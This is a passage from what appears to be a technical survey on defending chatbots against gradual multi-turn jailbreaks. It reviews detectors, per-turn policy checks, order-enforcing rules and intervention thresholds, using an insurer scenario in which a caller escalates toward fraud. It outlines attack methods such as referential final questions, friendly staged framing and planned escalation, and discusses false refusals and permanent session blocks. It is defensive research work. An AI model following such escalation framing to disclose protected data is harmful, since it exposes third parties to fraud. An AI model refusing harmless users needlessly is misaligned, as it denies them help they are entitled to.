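Testing on other people's data introduces another problem, because session length can separate the attacks from the comparison sessions. In CoSafe, the 1,050 comparison sessions are shorter than the 750 gradual attacks, and turn count alone gets an AUROC of 1.0. The weighted sum gets 0.9999, but that may reflect session length rather than escalation. A language model that read the transcripts got only 0.659. Many of the comparison sessions also contain direct attacks in a single message, so they aren't harmless.

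Mishra and colleagues then removed the difference in length by comparing the same 750 CoSafe attacks with 222 ordinary conversations that also had three user turns. These conversations came from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users have shared. None of the 972 sessions had appeared in CRA-Net's training data.

| Detector | AUROC on the 972 sessions |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.063 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 |
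| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 |

The weighted sum is almost always wrong here, because ordinary users change the subject more than these attackers do. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team that reads the whole transcript, performs much better than CRA-Net. But Mishra and colleagues recommend CRA-Net when an operator needs a quick score at every turn and needs to know which signal caused the alarm.

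The comparison is less informative than it looks, though, because the CoSafe attacks are mostly machine-written, while the harmless sessions come from real users. A detector could do well partly by telling machine-written text from human text. Mishra and colleagues describe the attacks as human-authored, but Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *CoSafe* that they had GPT-4 expand single harmful prompts into three-turn dialogues, and edited by hand only when GPT-4's safety rules interfered.

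In these attacks, the harmful question comes at the end and refers back to earlier turns, for instance by saying "a person with this condition" without naming the condition, so the risk doesn't rise gradually. A session audit has to use the earlier turns to interpret the question, but it doesn't have to add up small increases in risk. The format had mixed success at getting harmful answers from the models of the time. Yu and colleagues found that, compared with single prompts, it raised the share of harmful replies from 14.5 to 39.4 per cent for Llama 2 but lowered it from 34.9 to 11 per cent for Llama 3.

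A good ranking also doesn't give the operator a usable threshold. At the threshold Mishra and colleagues had set on their own sessions, CRA-Net caught only 20.7 per cent of the 750 attacks and falsely flagged 1.8 per cent of the harmless conversations. They also report that Qwen3Guard flagged every harmless session when set to catch 90 per cent of attacks. That is hard to reconcile with its AUROC of 0.997, so one of the two figures may be a mistake or an effect of tied scores.

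Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran into the length problem with a different method in *PsychoPass*, which treats a conversation as a path. Each message becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the program measures the shape of the line through the points. Path length is the total length of the steps. Displacement is the straight-line distance from the first point to the last, and directness is displacement divided by path length. In two dimensions, a conversation that moves three units east and then four units north has a path length of 7, a displacement of 5 and a directness of 0.71. Other measures capture how much the steps vary, whether the path circles back, and how long it keeps moving one way along a single dimension.

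The data are 7,525 escalating conversations of up to eight turns, in which one language model attacked three others and a copy of itself. About 70 per cent of the attacks succeeded. A simple classifier using the shape measures separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.991. Failed attacks used all eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average. Removing the turn count from the inputs barely changed the classifier's performance, because path length grows with every turn and gave it the same information.

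Ozmen and Majumdar next kept only the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.70. They calculated that length accounted for about 95 per cent of the classifier's original ability to separate the two groups, measured as the squared distance between them. This calculation assumes that length and shape contribute independently and follow bell curves.

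The remaining signal appears early, with an AUROC of 0.61 from the first two turns alone. A newer Llama Guard model that checks content scored 0.49 with four turns visible, no better than chance. This is mildly encouraging for early detection, but every conversation in the data was an attack. The measures predict which attacks will succeed, and the experiment did not test whether they can distinguish an attacker from the pharmacist. Even on the easier task of predicting success, only about 30 per cent of the alarms on the six-turn conversations were right, in a set where 22 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

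### Learning which messages to weigh

A detector can also learn directly from the text instead of using hand-made signals. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since the standard design compares every token with every other token. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each. Reading them as one text takes about 38 million comparisons in each layer of the network, compared with about 1.6 million for reading each message separately.

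The detector developed at the security company Zscaler works on two levels. The lower level processes each message separately and produces a summary vector for the message and a vector for each token. The upper level compares the summaries, taking into account the order of the messages and whether the user or the chatbot wrote them. If a summary lacks detail, the upper level can also use the token vectors from any message. It then combines this information into one probability for the conversation.

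The combining step uses attention, which is also a kind of weighted average. The network computes the weights from the content and averages descriptions of the messages rather than their risk scores. A final classifier then scores the result. The ceiling on averaged risk scores doesn't apply, because the scoring comes after the averaging.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8 per cent of the safe conversations. When they replaced the upper level with a plain average of the message summaries, the detector caught 75.6 per cent and wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent. This is the clearest experimental evidence against plain averaging, because the lower level had the same design in both versions.

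The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, caught 78.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent. The comparison favoured the detector, which had trained on similar types of attack and on conversations from several of the public chat collections that supplied the safe half of the test. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates, but collections can still differ in style and length, and the headline results don't control for length. The team also deliberately included harmless conversations that resemble attacks, such as long ones with increasingly specific questions, which makes the false-alarm figure more credible than one from casual chat alone.

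The test doesn't show whether the detector would catch an escalation early enough to stop it. Hu and colleagues define an early alarm as the first point where the probability crosses the threshold, but they score whole conversations, leaving out only the chatbot's final reply. In many of the attacks, the chatbot had presumably given harmful answers before that reply. The detector also keeps only the latest 24 messages, about twelve turns, so it loses the start of longer sessions.

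### Asking a model to read the history

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, avoid training altogether and give the judging to a language model with written instructions. Their system has four modules:

- The turn assessor rates the current message from 1 to 5.
- The history analyser reads the conversation and labels its direction safe or unsafe.
- The response evaluator judges whether a reply could help the user towards something harmful.
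- The decision module combines the three results and chooses how to respond.

If R is the rating of the current message, the score is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H,

where H is zero if the history analyser and the response evaluator raised no flag on the previous turn, and grows if one or both did. The bracket reduces the weight of the history as the current message gets worse. A message with a rating of 5 is bad enough by itself, so the history adds nothing, while for a harmless-looking message with a rating of 1 the history counts in full.

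Suppose two flags make H equal to 2. A message rated 1 then gets a score of 3, one rated 2 gets 3.5, and one rated 3 gets 4. The chatbot answers normally at scores up to 2.0, answers under extra safety instructions between 2.0 and 3.5, and refuses above 3.5. The module also adds a penalty if the score hasn't fallen over the last three turns, which would raise the message rated 2 above 3.5 and make the chatbot refuse. As written, this rule also penalizes a conversation whose score stays the same for all three turns.

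After one refusal, the system refuses everything else in the session. Ma and colleagues argue that later messages probably continue the same attack, and that judging them afresh would give the attacker more chances.

The tests of THRD used two small open models from 2024 and two automated attack programs, Tempest and X-Teaming. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 73 to 100 per cent of cases. With THRD, they succeeded in 0.2 to 4.0 per cent. Two older defences that judge each turn separately also held Tempest below 7 per cent, so judging history made very little difference against that program. It mattered a great deal against X-Teaming, in which several models plan the conversation together, because the older defences left success rates of 17.5 to 86.2 per cent.

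Getting a model to read the conversation seems to matter more than the exact formula used afterwards. For Llama 3 under X-Teaming, the full system let 1.6 per cent of attacks through. Removing one module at a time raised this to 26.1 per cent without the history analyser, 25.4 without the turn assessor, 17.1 without the response evaluator, and 5.2 without the permanent refusal. Changing the formula made much less difference. Ma and colleagues tried seven versions, including a plain weighted sum and one that didn't reduce the weight of history, and all of them kept attack success below 2 per cent against Tempest.

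The order of the turns had little effect. Shuffling the history before the analyser read it raised attack success from 0.7 to 1.3 per cent on one model and from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent on the other. Ma and colleagues take the increase as evidence that the system uses the sequence of the conversation. But the differences are very small for a test of 100 harmful goals, so the system probably relied mostly on the content of the earlier messages.

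The attacks in the test also escalated fast. THRD's first refusal came at turn one in 18 per cent of the X-Teaming attacks on Qwen2.5 and 29 per cent of those on Llama 3, and at turn two in more than half of the attacks on each model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a more patient attacker might do better. The checks are slow too, adding about 15 seconds per turn with one model and 22 with the other on a single consumer graphics card.

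The effect on ordinary users is harder to judge. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, THRD refused 12.4 per cent with Qwen2.5 and 18.8 per cent with Llama 3, about three percentage points more than the undefended models. XSTest contains only single questions, so it can't measure how the permanent refusal affects a long conversation. If a harmless user had a 2 per cent chance of a false refusal at each turn, independently of other turns, about 18 per cent of ten-turn sessions would end in a permanent block.

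Another weakness for the insurer is that the response evaluator checks a reply only after the user has received it, so the result affects the next turn. Ma and colleagues reason that one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack, but a reply that contains another person's claim does harm as soon as the user receives it. The flag can then only help protect the payout at turn five.

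## Checking the policy afresh at every turn

A running risk score indicates that a session is moving toward prohibited content, but the next reply may disclose that content. A policy check at each turn determines whether the chatbot may send that reply, and approval at an earlier turn doesn't carry over.

At every turn, the software around the model works through seven steps:

1. Receive the user's message.
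2. Load the rules and the session record, and look up the user's identity status and permissions again.
3. Check the request against the rules.
4. Have the model draft a reply. If the model asks for a tool, check that tool call before running it.
5. Check the draft, including any data that the tool returned.
6. Release the reply, alter it or withhold it.
7. Update the session record.

At turn four, the insurer's caller asks about the other policyholder's claim. Nothing in the wording of the request justifies a refusal at step 3, but if the identity field is empty, the software can refuse before the model looks anything up. The bereaved spouse has passed the identity check and has a right to the claim, so that request goes through and the draft check matters more. The draft might quote a doctor's letter that the spouse has no right to see, in which case the software could remove that passage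 and release the rest.

The update at step 7 should list what the user received, which may be less than the model drafted. If the software counted a withheld draft as a disclosure, the record would overstate what the user knows. The software should still log the refusal. It should also keep the withheld text out of the history sent to the model at the next turn, since the model might otherwise repeat it.

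### Before, during and after drafting

| Time of the check | What it can read | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before drafting | The request, the rules and the session record | Anything the chatbot will say |
| During drafting | The same, plus the reply so far | The rest of the reply |
| After drafting, before release | The whole reply | Nothing in the reply, but the user has to wait for it |
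| After release | The whole reply | Any power to stop it |

Checking a request before drafting a reply takes the least computation, and it is the only safe time to stop a tool call that changes something. But it misses cases where the chatbot reveals too much in answering an innocent question. A check on the finished draft catches those, but chatbots usually show their replies as they write them, so the operator must either make users wait for the complete reply or let them read it before the check is finished.

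*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which software holds the model's output in a hidden buffer until a sentence is complete. A guard model then reads the reply up to that point while the chatbot writes the next sentence. The user sees only sentences that have passed, so the display runs about one sentence behind the model. Checking every token would be faster still, but a guard model that reads half a sentence often has too little text to judge.

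Across five test collections, SentGuard flagged 90.5 per cent of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4 per cent of safe ones at some point. The version of Qwen3Guard that checks every token caught about 70 per cent within two sentences, averaged over the same collections, with slightly more false alarms. On complete replies, SentGuard performed about as well as the ordinary version of Qwen3Guard, so its advantage is earlier detection. Its false alarm rate varied widely between collections, reaching 15 per cent on one.

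SentGuard would not have helped much at turn four. Yu and colleagues define the guard's input as one user query and its reply, so it checks each exchange in isolation. Each sentence about the claim would look like ordinary customer service. The buffer also holds back a damaging sentence only if the guard flags that sentence, which is hard to ensure when one sentence can contain a whole account number.

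### When the conversation itself misleads

A check that includes the conversation history can detect harm that no single turn contains, but it also takes in everything the user has said to make the next request look normal. By turn five, the insurer's first caller has spoken of "our policy" and received four helpful answers, so a request to change the payout account looks like a routine final step. Checking that request alone would exclude the misleading context, but it would also exclude the evidence that the caller has just obtained details of someone else's claim.

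One test shows how strongly the story can affect the chatbot. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, scripted a three-stage conversation that began with a harmless software project and ended with a request for a prohibited feature, presented as the next part of the project. Schwarz ran it 50 times on each of three models, all now old. No run produced a warning before the last stage. At that stage, the models correctly identified what the feature did in all 150 runs and wrote code for it in 125.

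Schwarz recommends scoring the newest request again in isolation, so that trust from earlier turns can't excuse it. The advice is sensible for this script, because the last request openly described the prohibited capability. But the benchmark ran only the staged version and didn't test the recommended check, so it can't show how much of the failure came from the friendly framing or how much the check would have prevented. Schwarz also recommends looking for sudden jumps in technical risk, which requires the earlier turns.

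The framing may affect a separate checker less than it affects the chatbot. *AMEL* (2026) tested whether the tone of earlier messages shifts a language model's judgments in three areas and found a shift in all of them. Five turns of one-sided history had the same effect as fifty. For content moderation, the effect was small and its size uncertain. Negative history shifted judgments about 1.5 times as much as positive history, so pleasantries probably have less influence than negative messages.

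A checker that ignores the earlier conversation can also misjudge a message, because people refer back to what they have already said. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared chatbots' answers to a full conversation with their answers to its final message alone. An estimated 44.7 per cent differed materially, and in 14.4 per cent the difference involved a refusal or a request for clarification. The study did not measure policy verdicts, but a checker that receives only "and what about the other one?" can't tell what the user is asking for either.

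### Three tests of reading more history

Cumulative Query Auditing is a defence that checks all of a user's messages together. After each new message, the software joins them into one text, leaving out the chatbot's replies, and uses a language model to judge whether the text as a whole is harmful. If it is, the chatbot refuses.

The audit lowered the success rates of four kinds of multi-turn attack on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 54–91 per cent to 19–65 per cent. An ordinary input filter, which used a language model to screen messages, lowered the success rate of one of these attacks only from 87 to 84 per cent, while the audit lowered it to 48 per cent. The audit refused none of 52 harmless requests put through a similar multi-turn format, but with so small a sample, the true false refusal rate could be nearly 6 per cent.

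The audit is proven to stop every attack of this type, assuming the joined messages look about as harmful as the sum of their separate contributions. The attacks that still succeeded suggest that this assumption often fails. The insurer's example shows one reason, which is that five routine questions about verification, documents, a policy, a claim and a bank account still look routine when a program joins them.

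Two other studies found that conversation history made detection worse. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) adapted GradSafe, a detector for single messages. GradSafe adds the agreeing word "Sure" after the user's text and computes a gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that word more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, so GradSafe scores a text by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and a stored average for known harmful requests.

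To apply this to conversations, the researchers slid a window over the user's messages, scored the text in each window and kept the highest score. A one-message window checks each turn in isolation. They compared attacks with 2,000 harmless WildChat conversations, sampled to have a similar distribution of lengths.

| Text scored at once | Llama 3.1, human-written attacks | Llama 3.1, successful automated escalation | Qwen2.5, human-written attacks |
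|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| Three messages | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| Seven messages | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All messages | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Llama 3.1, the detector's AUROC on the human-written attacks was highest when it read one message at a time. On Qwen2.5, it was highest when the detector read the whole history, although no setting did much better than guessing. How much of the conversation the detector should read therefore has to be tested separately for each model.

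The middle column is the most relevant to gradual escalation, and every setting failed there. Checking one message at a time did no better than chance, and with longer windows the detector ranked successful attacks as safer than ordinary conversation. Sheta and colleagues explain that the user's messages in such a conversation are formal and neutral, and that the harmful material appears in the chatbot's replies, which this detector doesn't read. By contrast, 146 of the 537 human-written attacks were categorized as "direct request". An isolated check can do well on such attacks because they contain a harmful message it can detect.

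The choice of harmless conversations mattered even more than the window. The three-message version had an AUROC of 0.98 against machine-written harmless chats, but 0.76 against real ones from WildChat. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the machine-written chats wrongly flagged 91 per cent of the real ones.

The other unfavourable result comes from Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, a paper mainly about setting alarm thresholds. They tested the smallest Llama Guard 3 model, which has one billion parameters, with and without the earlier turns. In both cases they set it to halt 5 per cent of harmless conversations, then counted the attacks that still succeeded. When the guard read both messages and replies, including the earlier turns let more attacks succeed on five of six datasets.

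The size of the loss depended on who wrote the attacks. On the four datasets in which a language model played the attacker, history raised the attack success rate by 21 to 38 percentage points, for example from 22.6 to 60.6 per cent. It made little difference on the two datasets based on human attackers, where one result was 1.2 points worse and the other 3.5 points better. When the guard had to decide before seeing the newest reply, history again hurt on the four machine-written datasets and helped slightly on the other two. Zhang and colleagues tested only one guard model with and without history, a small one from 2024. Larger models may use the history better.

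### Dilution

Dilution is a likely reason for these losses. If a detector gives the whole text a single score, one harmful message among many harmless ones contributes only part of that score.

A simplified version of the gradient detector shows how this works. Suppose one harmful message produces an arrow of length 1 pointing exactly in the reference direction, and each harmless message produces an arrow of length 1 at right angles to it and to all the others. If the detector adds the arrows of one harmful message and k harmless ones, the cosine with the reference direction is

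1 ÷ √(1 + k).

The score is 1 for the harmful message alone, 0.5 after adding three harmless messages, and 0.33 after adding eight.

Suppose instead that the harm is spread evenly, so that every message points slightly towards the reference direction, with a cosine of 0.3, and the rest of each arrow is again at right angles to the others. One message scores 0.3, but five together score 0.58, because the small harmful parts add up while the unrelated parts mostly don't. Whether a longer window helps therefore depends on whether the harm is concentrated in one message or spread over several, which the operator can't know in advance. The automated attacks in the gradient study match neither case, since the user's messages apparently contained almost nothing that pointed in the reference direction.

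Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured dilution on 15 guard models. They hid a short harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 to about 32,000 words. The share of harmful passages the models caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. When they filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage instead, detection fell by only 18 points, so most of the decline came from the harmless text rather than from length alone.

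Their measurements inside six of the models agree with this. As the harmless text grew, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The drop in detection varied widely between models. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86 per cent to almost zero, while that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell from 84 to 69 per cent. A five-turn session is also much shorter than most of these texts. At about 1,000 words, WildGuard still caught 76 per cent and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 82 per cent.

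Chen and colleagues recommend splitting a long text into chunks and checking each one, which raised the average performance of six guard models by 22 per cent across five benchmarks. This works well for a harmful passage buried in a long document but poorly for gradual escalation, because splitting could separate requests that become harmful in combination.

### Why run both

An isolated check and a history-aware check fail on different sessions. The isolated check is suited to catching a harmful last request with a friendly cover story, while the history-aware check is suited to catching requests that are harmful only together. In one test of THRD, the four-module defence, about a quarter of the attacks got through when either the module that rates the current message or the one that reads the history was removed, compared with almost none with all four modules in place.

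The simplest way to combine the two checks is to stop the reply if either raises an alarm, but this also combines their false alarms. If the isolated check wrongly halts 2 per cent of harmless sessions and the history-aware one halts 3 per cent, together they halt between 3 and 5 per cent, depending on how often they wrongly halt the same sessions.

An operator can also run a check that uses the recorded facts without the transcript. At turn four, this check could receive the newest request and the record's fields for identity, permissions and released details. It would have the evidence that the caller is unverified, without the remarks about "our policy". Its input is short enough to avoid dilution, and the user has little room to argue. But it can't follow every reference to earlier turns, so it doesn't replace the check that reads the transcript.

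### Rules that depend on order

Some rules can't be checked against a single reply because they concern what must happen first. For example, an insurer may disclose a claim only after confirming the caller's identity. Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues (2026) give an example from American healthcare in *All Required, In Order*. A caller asks whether a named patient has cover and how much the patient has to pay, and the agent states the amount. The caller then asks for the patient's date of birth, and the agent gives it before asking the caller to confirm their identity. Every answer may be accurate, but the call breaks the privacy rules, and the agent has also given away a detail that callers often use to prove who they are.

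Their method divides a conversation into phases, such as confirming identity, checking coverage and explaining costs. For each phase, an evaluator records when it started, when it was first properly finished, and whether it passed. The conversation has to meet two conditions:

- Coverage: every required phase passed.
- OrderSafe: no phase began before the safety-critical phases it depends on had finished.

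If the identity check finishes at time e and disclosure starts at time s, OrderSafe requires e < s. An agent who forgets the identity check until after disclosure starts can still satisfy Coverage by doing it late, but can no longer satisfy OrderSafe.

Kulkarni and colleagues designed the method to review conversations, and it doesn't block anything itself. The OrderSafe condition is easy to enforce live, though, because the software only has to block each phase until the earlier ones are complete. For the insurer's first caller, that would stop the policy lookup at turn three, since no identity check has taken place.

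The times have to be more precise than the turn number. The bereaved spouse passes the identity check at turn three, and the chatbot looks up the shared policy in the same turn. If the log records only "turn three" for both, the strict inequality fails and the program blocks a legitimate caller. Changing the rule to e ≤ s would admit the spouse, but it would also admit a caller who received the details before passing the check in the same turn. Logging the order of events within the turn avoids both mistakes.

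Some systems apply such rules during the conversation. *SpecGuard* (2026) converts each turn into a set of true-or-false facts and writes prohibited patterns in temporal logic, a notation for describing the order of events. It compiles each pattern into a small program that updates its state as new facts arrive. Each alarm comes with the turns and facts that caused it, so a reviewer can verify it without trusting a risk score. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes a similar system, TemporalGuard, whose rules refer to the past. For the insurer, one such rule would be that the chatbot may release a claim only if the identity system has already confirmed the caller.

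Tool-using agents allow even tighter control, because the software can prevent the model from producing a tool call that breaks the required order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports full compliance and no harmful outcomes for such a system on several benchmarks. Full compliance means the agents obeyed the written rules, so a harmful sequence that no rule covers would still go through.

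The logic is also only as reliable as the facts it is given. If a language model mistook the first caller's remark about a supervisor for an identity check, the program would correctly apply the rule to a false premise. The language model should therefore supply only softer facts, such as the topic of a request.

### Checking each rule separately

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that language models judge a rule more leniently when it appears within a full set of rules than when it appears alone. This happened even with some of the most important rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. One of these was the rule to stay within an agreed scope of action. An operator whose policy has many rules could reduce the problem by asking the judge about one rule at a time, or by loading only the rules that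 apply at that turn.

In *RAVR-S*, Pelekhov tests the approach on therapy chatbots. At each turn, a verifier checks the draft against 58 typed conditions (yes-or-no tests of defined kinds) and lists which ones it meets and which it violates. A separate call to a language model estimates the patient's trust, distress and fatigue on scales from 0 to 3. The system generates three candidate replies, chooses the one that best suits the patient's expected state, and repairs any violations. The list of violations makes the "alter" option at step 6 practical because it shows what to rewrite.

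Over eight-turn sessions, RAVR-S complied with policy 100 per cent of the time and put harmful pressure on the patient in 4.2 per cent of cases. A comparison system that criticised and rewrote its own replies without such a list applied harmful pressure in 37.5 per cent. But in an earlier study with human judges, that comparison system beat a version of Pelekhov's system that didn't track the patient's state. Pelekhov also created the benchmark for the eight-turn sessions, and the patients in it aren't trying to defeat the checks. An insurer would need to replace the trust and fatigue fields with others, such as verified identity and details released.

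Such conditions can produce more consistent decisions than a judge that reads the rules, but they aren't always more accurate. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on single exchanges with mental-health chatbots. In the paper's system, a language model answers factual questions about the exchange, a text search answers one more, and a program applies four clinician-approved rules to the sixteen facts. The alternative was to have the same model read the same rules and judge the exchange itself.

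The judge's verdicts called for adding a crisis helpline to 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a helpline was present, it answered correctly for 54 of those 55. The program never makes this error, because it applies the rule to the recorded fact. However, it raised more false crisis alarms than the judge, 48 per cent against 28. When a fact is uncertain, the program assumes the dangerous answer, which makes false alarms more likely. Revising the rules and the wording of the factual questions also increased the share of harmless borderline prompts it blocked, from 6 to 16 per cent. Lyu and colleagues traced most of that increase to the new wording of the questions. Tracing it would have been much harder with a judge that returns only a verdict.

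### Repeating the rules is not the same as checking them

A cheaper alternative is to remind the chatbot of the rules and rely on it to follow them. In a sense this already happens, because the model receives the system instructions again at every turn. *PluralisticBehaviorSuite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on six models that are now old. The researchers had a language model write 300 company policies containing 1,100 testable rules in total. For each test, they put the relevant policy in the system instructions and tried to get the model being tested to break one of the policy's rules.

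With a single message, the tested models broke the rules in less than 4 per cent of cases. When a team of attacking language models planned an escalating conversation of up to seven turns, the tested models broke between 25 and 84 per cent of the rules, even though the policy was present throughout. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since the attackers had five strategies for each rule and needed only one to work. But the extra turns alone don't explain the failures. When two to four permitted requests preceded a prohibited one, without adaptive planning, failure rates stayed below 8 per cent for every model and below 2 per cent for five of the six.

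A separate check would also need the company's policy. Varshney and colleagues ran the prohibited requests through a standard content filter, which classified nearly all of them as safe because they broke business rules but involved no violence, abuse or other conventional harm. The insurer's rule about claim details is also a business rule.

Periodic reminders may work little better than a one-time instruction. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users who held unsupported beliefs. Each user talked to a chatbot that received grounding prompts at intervals, to one that received a safety role once, and to one that received neither. Automated judges rated how far the chatbot endorsed the beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the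 rating by 0.55 points compared with no intervention, but differed from the one-time instruction by only 0.03 points, well within the margin of error.

The pilot had nine simulated users, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Endorsing a false belief is also different from releasing a claim file. Liu and colleagues didn't compare reminders with a separate check that can withhold a reply. A reminder leaves the decision to the model that the user is trying to persuade. A separate check can keep a claim file from the caller even if the insurer's model has agreed at turn four to share it.

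## Whether to step in at explanation, disclosure or execution

A check that can withhold any reply still needs a rule for which one to withhold. Stopping the first caller at turn one would prevent all the later harm, but the insurer would also have to stop everyone else who asks how it verifies callers. By turn five the evidence is much better, but the caller has already read someone else's claim.

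### What a mistake costs at each stage

| Stage | Evidence of intent | Cost of a wrong refusal | Cost of a missed case | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Almost none | Many people lose a useful answer | Usually small, since the answer is often public | No, but there is little to undo |
| Disclosure | Weak in the wording, better in identity and permission records | An entitled person can't get their information | Large for the person whose details leak | No |
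| Execution with a tool | The requested action itself | A delay, if the operator holds the action instead of refusing it | Largest, since money or access may be gone | Sometimes, and a held action has not happened yet |
| Execution as text | The finished text the user asks for | The user has to write it alone | The user has something ready to use | No |

Most people who ask how an insurer verifies callers are customers about to go through the check, so the question is weak evidence of bad intent. Early turns are just as uninformative to language models, and no run of Schwarz's staged software project produced a warning before the last request.

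At the disclosure stage, the operator may have facts that don't depend on the user's wording, such as an empty identity field. The operator has to use them before the reply appears, because the user can remember what it said even if it is later deleted.

Execution through a tool is the only stage where the operator can wait without giving the user anything in the meantime. The software can hold a change of payout account until someone other than the person typing confirms it. A chatbot that only writes text has no such action to hold. The user has a fraudulent letter as soon as it appears on the screen, so the last chance to stop it is when the draft is checked.

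A simple comparison of costs shows how much suspicion each stage requires. Let p be the probability that the user is malicious, R the cost of refusing a harmless user, and M the cost of letting a malicious one continue. Refusing is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × R, which means

p > R ÷ (R + M).

Suppose a wrong refusal at turn one costs the insurer £5 in goodwill, while answering a malicious caller costs £1, because the rules are on its website anyway. The insurer should refuse only if the chance that the caller is malicious is above 83 per cent. At turn four, suppose a wrong refusal costs £20 and a leaked claim costs £1,000. The insurer should then refuse if the chance is above 2 per cent. At turn five, holding the change for a day might cost a harmless customer £5, while a stolen payout costs £5,000, so a hold is justified if the chance of fraud is above 0.1 per cent. If one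 such request in 500 is fraudulent, the insurer should hold all of them, whatever the session audit found.

The prices are invented, and a leaked medical claim is hard to price. But the order of the three thresholds would stay the same even if the prices changed a lot. The formula also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. If the caller can find the same answer elsewhere in a minute, M is close to zero and almost no level of suspicion justifies refusing.

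### Five tests for the boundaries

To use different thresholds, the software has to know which stage a draft reply or tool call belongs to. Five questions help to place it, and none requires a guess about the user's motives:

- **Specific:** Does it concern a particular person, account or target, or give exact quantities, settings or wording?
- **Usable:** Could the user act on it as it stands, without more skill or information?
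- **Protected:** Does a law, contract or company rule restrict who may have it?
- **Additional:** What does it add to the details already released in this session?
- **External:** Does it change anything outside the chat?

A draft reply that contains specific or protected information has reached at least the disclosure stage, and one that delivers a finished product or has an external effect has reached the execution stage. A reply can also move up a stage because of what it adds to the details the user already has. For example, a date of birth matters more once the user has the policy number and the address.

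The operator's software can answer the questions about protection and external effects from its permission database and its list of tools. It needs the session record to work out what a reply adds. A model often has to judge whether something is specific or usable, so those two answers will be less reliable.

| Test | Turn 1: caller checks | Turn 2: proof documents | Turn 3: shared policy | Turn 4: the other person's claim | Turn 5: payout account |
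|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usable | No | As a checklist, for real or forged papers | Partly, for impersonation | Yes, for impersonation or blackmail | Yes |
| Protected | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Additional | Nothing released before | A little | Identifies the policy | Links the policy to a person's claim | No new details |
| External | No | No | No | No | Yes |

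The tests give the same answers for the bereaved spouse because they are about the content. The insurer can use those answers to decide what it must find out about the caller before it goes further. It can answer turns one and two for anybody, but it needs proof of entitlement at turns three and four and confirmation from outside the chat at turn five.

The insurer can't tell the two callers apart at turns one and two, and has no good reason to try. At turns three and four, the identity check distinguishes them unless the first caller's forged papers were convincing or the spouse's paperwork is still in the post. Until that paperwork arrives, the insurer has to refuse the spouse too. That refusal is wrong, but it delays the claim by some days rather than preventing it, particularly if the chatbot explains how to register.

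The spouse in the example never asks to change the payout account, but another widow or widower might. The insurer could phone the other policyholder on a number it had on file before the session. If that person is alive, the call would probably expose the false claim. If that person has died, nobody answers, and the insurer has to keep the hold in place until it confirms the death.

### The turn that completes the harm

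*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly which turn is the right one for stepping in. Its monitor, TurnGate, reads the earlier turns, the newest message and the draft reply, together called xₜ, before the user sees the reply. A function Suff(xₜ, g) equals 1 if a capable person could achieve the harmful goal g with the information in xₜ, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn t* is the first turn where Suff equals 1. In a harmless session, Suff never equals 1, so t* is infinite.

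TurnGate can pass the draft or block it, and a block ends the session. If it blocks before t*, the turn at which the user would get enough to do harm, it withholds useful answers too soon, and if it blocks after t*, the user already has what they need.

The definition includes the draft reply because the same questions can be safe or dangerous depending on the answers. At turn four, a draft that explains how to register as entitled doesn't complete any harm, but one that quotes the claim might. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish the two cases.

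The right turn also depends on which harm the operator counts. t* is turn four if the attacker's goal is to learn what is in the claim, and turn five if it is to steal the payout. TurnGate isn't given the goal during a session and has to infer it from patterns in its training data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure turn varies with what the attacker already knew and with the model that judges sufficiency.

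They turn the definition into a score with five outcomes:

- A harmless session that runs to its end earns a reward.
- A harmless session that the monitor blocks incurs a penalty.
- A harmful session blocked exactly at t* earns a reward.
- A harmful session that gets past t* incurs a penalty.
- A harmful session blocked before t* incurs a penalty multiplied by 1 − φ.

The last rule gives partial credit for blocking close to t*. In one version, φ is the turn of the block divided by t*, so if t* is 4, blocking at turn 2 halves the penalty. A stricter version gives no credit for early blocks, and another squares the fraction.

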